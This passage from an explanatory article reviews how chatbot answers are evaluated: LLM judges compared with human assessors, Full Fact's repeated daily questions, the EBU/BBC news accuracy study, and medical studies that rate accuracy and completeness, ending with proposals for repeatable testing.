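Automatic scores agree more closely with assessors' when people do part of the work. When assessors edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to answers, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. At that level, the scores would still put about one pair of answers in six in a different order from the assessors'. Editing took about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours to write a list from scratch, and the same list can be used to score every system.

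All these comparisons also assume that the judge's mistakes have not shaped the systems. Scores can stop reflecting answer quality when developers build systems around the judge's criteria.

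## What have outside tests of AI chatbots measured and found?

OpenAI and Perplexity built tests and ran their own systems on them. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and medical researchers have also tested chatbots, with access only to the answers. Most of the judges in these tests were people.

### The same questions every day

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's team marked the repeated answers by hand. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade news report, they tested five models. The marking used five criteria:

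| Criterion | What the judges look for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources and honest statements of uncertainty |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be old |
| Consistency | The same answer over time and under different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on questions that matter to democracy |

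The list does not include completeness, but some of the faults were omissions. Several models described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If an answer doesn't say that a rule applies only in England, it is false for a reader in Scotland.

The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

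A test on a single day can miss such changes. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on any given day. Two tests on different days will then give different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if nobody has altered the chatbot. Daily testing lets the evaluator report the share of days on which the answer was right, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of questions. Asking 22 questions for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they reveal little about how it would answer other questions.

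Consistency is also of little value by itself, because a chatbot that gives the same outdated figure every day is perfectly consistent. A good answer has to change when the government changes a rule, so the evaluator needs dated reference answers.

### Thirty-nine errors or 67

Full Fact started with a trial in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors. For example, several models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as a real photograph.

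Full Fact's list of errors has 39 entries, but an entry can cover several models. For example, one entry covers four models that gave the wrong date for the same video of a march. Counting each model's mistake separately gives 67 errors. We can't calculate an error rate from either figure, because Full Fact's account of the trial doesn't include the number of questions. The questions were also harder than average, since they concerned claims that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, often during breaking news.

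OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a channel meant for software developers, not the websites and apps that most people use. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The objection about access is fair, because the consumer product may run a different model or search the web differently. Google's retest is weaker evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the chatbot could have found Full Fact's own articles.

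Several chatbots did correct themselves in this way, often citing the fact check. That is good for users but makes evaluation harder, because a chatbot that can search the web may find the answers to a published test. The new benchmark has this problem too. The charity Full Fact promised in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full, and the first report includes both the questions and the reference answers. This lets anyone check the marking, but a chatbot may do better on those questions next time without having become more reliable in general.

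### Journalists rate answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC, which the EBU reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants: ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Gemini (running 2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. They collected the answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

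The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from real searches. The organisers preferred subjects that many of the broadcasters had covered and did not consider difficulty. Unlike in ordinary use, each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

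A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They also rated context, meaning whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer, which is close to completeness. For each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

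The report's headline figure is that 45% of answers had a significant issue on at least one criterion. Including minor issues, the figure was 81%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The last two columns are calculated from the report's counts, and "factual accuracy" leaves out a separate rating for direct quotes.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
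|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini came last by a wide margin because of its sourcing, although it had the smallest share of answers with significant factual errors. Its lead over Perplexity on factual errors is small enough to be chance, and Gemini did worst on direct quotes. An answer with no direct source counted as having a significant sourcing issue, however accurate it was. A journalist who needs to trace a claim may agree with that rule, but a reader who only wants to know why Trudeau resigned may not.

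Counting an answer as bad if it fails on any criterion also makes the share of bad answers depend on the number of criteria. If an answer had a 10% chance of a significant issue on each of six criteria, and the chances were independent, it would have a 47% chance of at least one. With three criteria, the chance would be 27%.

The rule does avoid counting one mistake several times. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio sketch and presented it as fact. The evaluator criticised the answer's sourcing, its context and its failure to separate opinion from fact. An average over the criteria would have counted that mistake three times.

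Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake is a short fact, but 47% of the answers about it had a significant issue. The EBU attributes this to assistants' difficulty with stories whose details keep changing.

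The report doesn't say how often two journalists agreed. The broadcasters' project teams checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue, and the EBU's central team checked the data again. These checks would have caught journalists who were too harsh, but were less likely to catch serious errors that a journalist had missed. The judges were independent of the AI companies but had a stake in the results, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how the assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the judges from favouring one over another, but could not stop them from being too harsh on all four.

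### Separate scales for medical answers

Medical researchers often rate accuracy and completeness separately. In an influential early test, 33 physicians wrote questions for ChatGPT at three levels of difficulty and graded its answers (Goodman et al., 2023, *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*). One easy question, about a cancer that affects the skin, was "What are the first-line treatments for Stage IA mycosis fungoides?" (quoted in the preprint, *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*).

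*A Qualitative Evaluation of ChatGPT4 and PaLM2's Response to Patient's Questions* scored accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct) and completeness from 1 to 3, with 3 defined as "complete plus additional context". A physician who followed that wording would give a full answer with nothing extra only a 2. Adding background could therefore raise an answer's completeness score, though it might lower the score on a test of relevance.

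Goodman and colleagues reported accuracy and completeness separately. On the main set of 180 questions, the median was 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. Both medians are high, but 36 of the 180 answers scored 2 or lower for accuracy. The completeness ratings also seem to leave out 15 answers, since physicians rated 96 comprehensive, 47 adequate and 22 incomplete, for a total of 165. The number of completely incorrect answers was also 15. If those were the ones excluded, the average for completeness describes only answers that were at least partly right.

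The two scores had a correlation of 0.4, so an answer's accuracy only weakly predicted its completeness, which supports reporting both. Some later researchers have also scored relevance. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* (2026), six experts rated answers about a chest deformity in children for accuracy, completeness and relevance, the three qualities that Diekema and colleagues had named. Each point on the six-point accuracy scale has a definition, but experts still have to decide when an error is only a minor flaw, because a 4 is "generally accurate, with only a few errors" and a 5 is "highly accurate, with only minor flaws".

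### Questions written to mislead

In April 2026, newspapers reported that chatbots gave poor answers to medical questions half the time, a figure from a *BMJ Open* study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, they put 50 questions to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. The questions were split evenly among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

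The experts considered accuracy, completeness and whether the chatbot gave unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. They used criteria set in advance to place each answer in one of three categories. *When AI gets health questions wrong*, an article by Jeukendrup, one of the researchers, reports that 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes one about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The wording assumes these benefits exist, so a good answer has to correct that assumption first. Open questions were much more likely than closed ones to produce bad answers, and accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

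Jeukendrup defends the design by saying that real users' questions are often shaped by fear, headlines and prior beliefs. The researchers also acknowledged that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Both points are reasonable. Misleading questions often produced bad advice in the test, but the rate of one answer in five would apply to ordinary users only if their questions were equally misleading. The finding that chatbots did better on vaccines than on nutrition also rests on a small sample of ten questions per subject.

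Chatbots can also answer ordinary questions badly. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on patients' requests for advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%.

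### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The EBU's 45% and the 19.6% from *BMJ Open* don't support the conclusion that chatbots are worse at news than at medicine, because the tests differed on almost every decision that a formal method has to specify.

| Decision | EBU and BBC | Goodman and colleagues | *BMJ Open* study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a bad answer | Could materially mislead the reader | None; scores only | Could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm |
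| Combination | A significant issue on any criterion is enough | None; two separate scores | Experts choose one category |
| Questions | Popular searches | Physicians' own, at three levels of difficulty | Written to provoke bad answers |

In the table, the EBU threshold is for accuracy, and the *BMJ Open* threshold covers all problematic answers, not only the highly problematic ones. Both depend on the likely effect on a reader, so unlike a plain count of claims, they separate serious errors from trivial ones. But the judge must imagine that reader. Words such as "could" and "plausibly" are easy to satisfy, and a cautious expert may apply them to almost any incomplete answer.

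*ChatGPT provides acceptable responses to patient questions regarding common shoulder pathology* (2024) reports how closely raters agreed when using scales like Goodman's. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.77 for completeness but only 0.48 for accuracy, though with wide margins of error. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the raters disagreed about the facts, because the average accuracy score for each of the five conditions was between 5.1 and 5.8 out of 6. When nearly every answer gets a 5 or a 6, even one-point disagreements lower the correlation sharply. Evaluators should therefore report, along with the correlation, how often raters gave the same score and how often they differed by more than a point.

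The source of the questions can matter as much as the threshold. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT 256 questions about a type of tumour. It correctly answered 47.4% of those from question banks, 71.7% of those based on patients' questions, and 78.3% of those based on medical guidelines. The overall figure of 55.8% therefore depends mostly on how many questions came from the question banks.

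### How quickly the results age

Human rating is slow, and companies replace models within months. The default model in the free version of ChatGPT changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 between the EBU's test in June 2025 and its report that October. The *BMJ Open* study appeared 14 months after its researchers asked their questions. The answers were 16 months old when Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported in the *Irish Times* that a fifth of them were highly problematic.

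Newer systems may do better. A test from late 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. No answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. But the test covered only 11 answers per chatbot, on a subject with far less misinformation than vaccines or nutrition, so it doesn't show how much chatbots have improved since February 2025.

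The BBC took part in two rounds, so its figures are a better measure of change. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Some of the drop may be due to the questions. The organisers had to choose the second set further in advance, so it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

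Chatbots seem to keep making the same kinds of error even as their error rates change. In 2025, the EBU found that assistants struggled with facts that were still changing, and in 2026 Full Fact found newer models presenting old policies as current. Readers can therefore still use an old test to decide which answers to double-check, even when its error rates no longer apply.

### What a repeatable test would need

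To compare rounds of testing, an evaluator must know whether the systems, the questions or the judges have changed. The system is the easiest of these to document. The evaluator should record the date, the language, the exact model if the company reveals it, and whether the answer came from the consumer product or the developer channel. The evaluator should also save the full answer with its sources.

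An evaluation needs two sets of questions. A fixed set, kept private, allows comparisons over time. A fresh set, drawn from what people currently ask, shows how systems deal with new events, and the evaluator can publish it after use. Questions written to mislead should be grouped and scored separately. Asking every question on several days would distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation.

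Judges can become stricter or more lenient without noticing. Mixing some answers from the previous round with the new ones, without telling the judges which are old, can reveal this. If the old answers now get lower marks, the judges have become stricter. Judges must rate each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, as the EBU instructed its journalists. At least two people should independently rate a sample of the answers, including some that the first judge found faultless.

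These evaluations take time, and the EBU acknowledged that they have to become faster, more frequent and larger. The EBU (2025) said in its press release it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A model judge could mark every answer within hours of a new chatbot release, while people rate a random sample to measure the judge's errors. The evaluator could then publish a provisional result while that version is still in use and correct it once the human ratings are complete.
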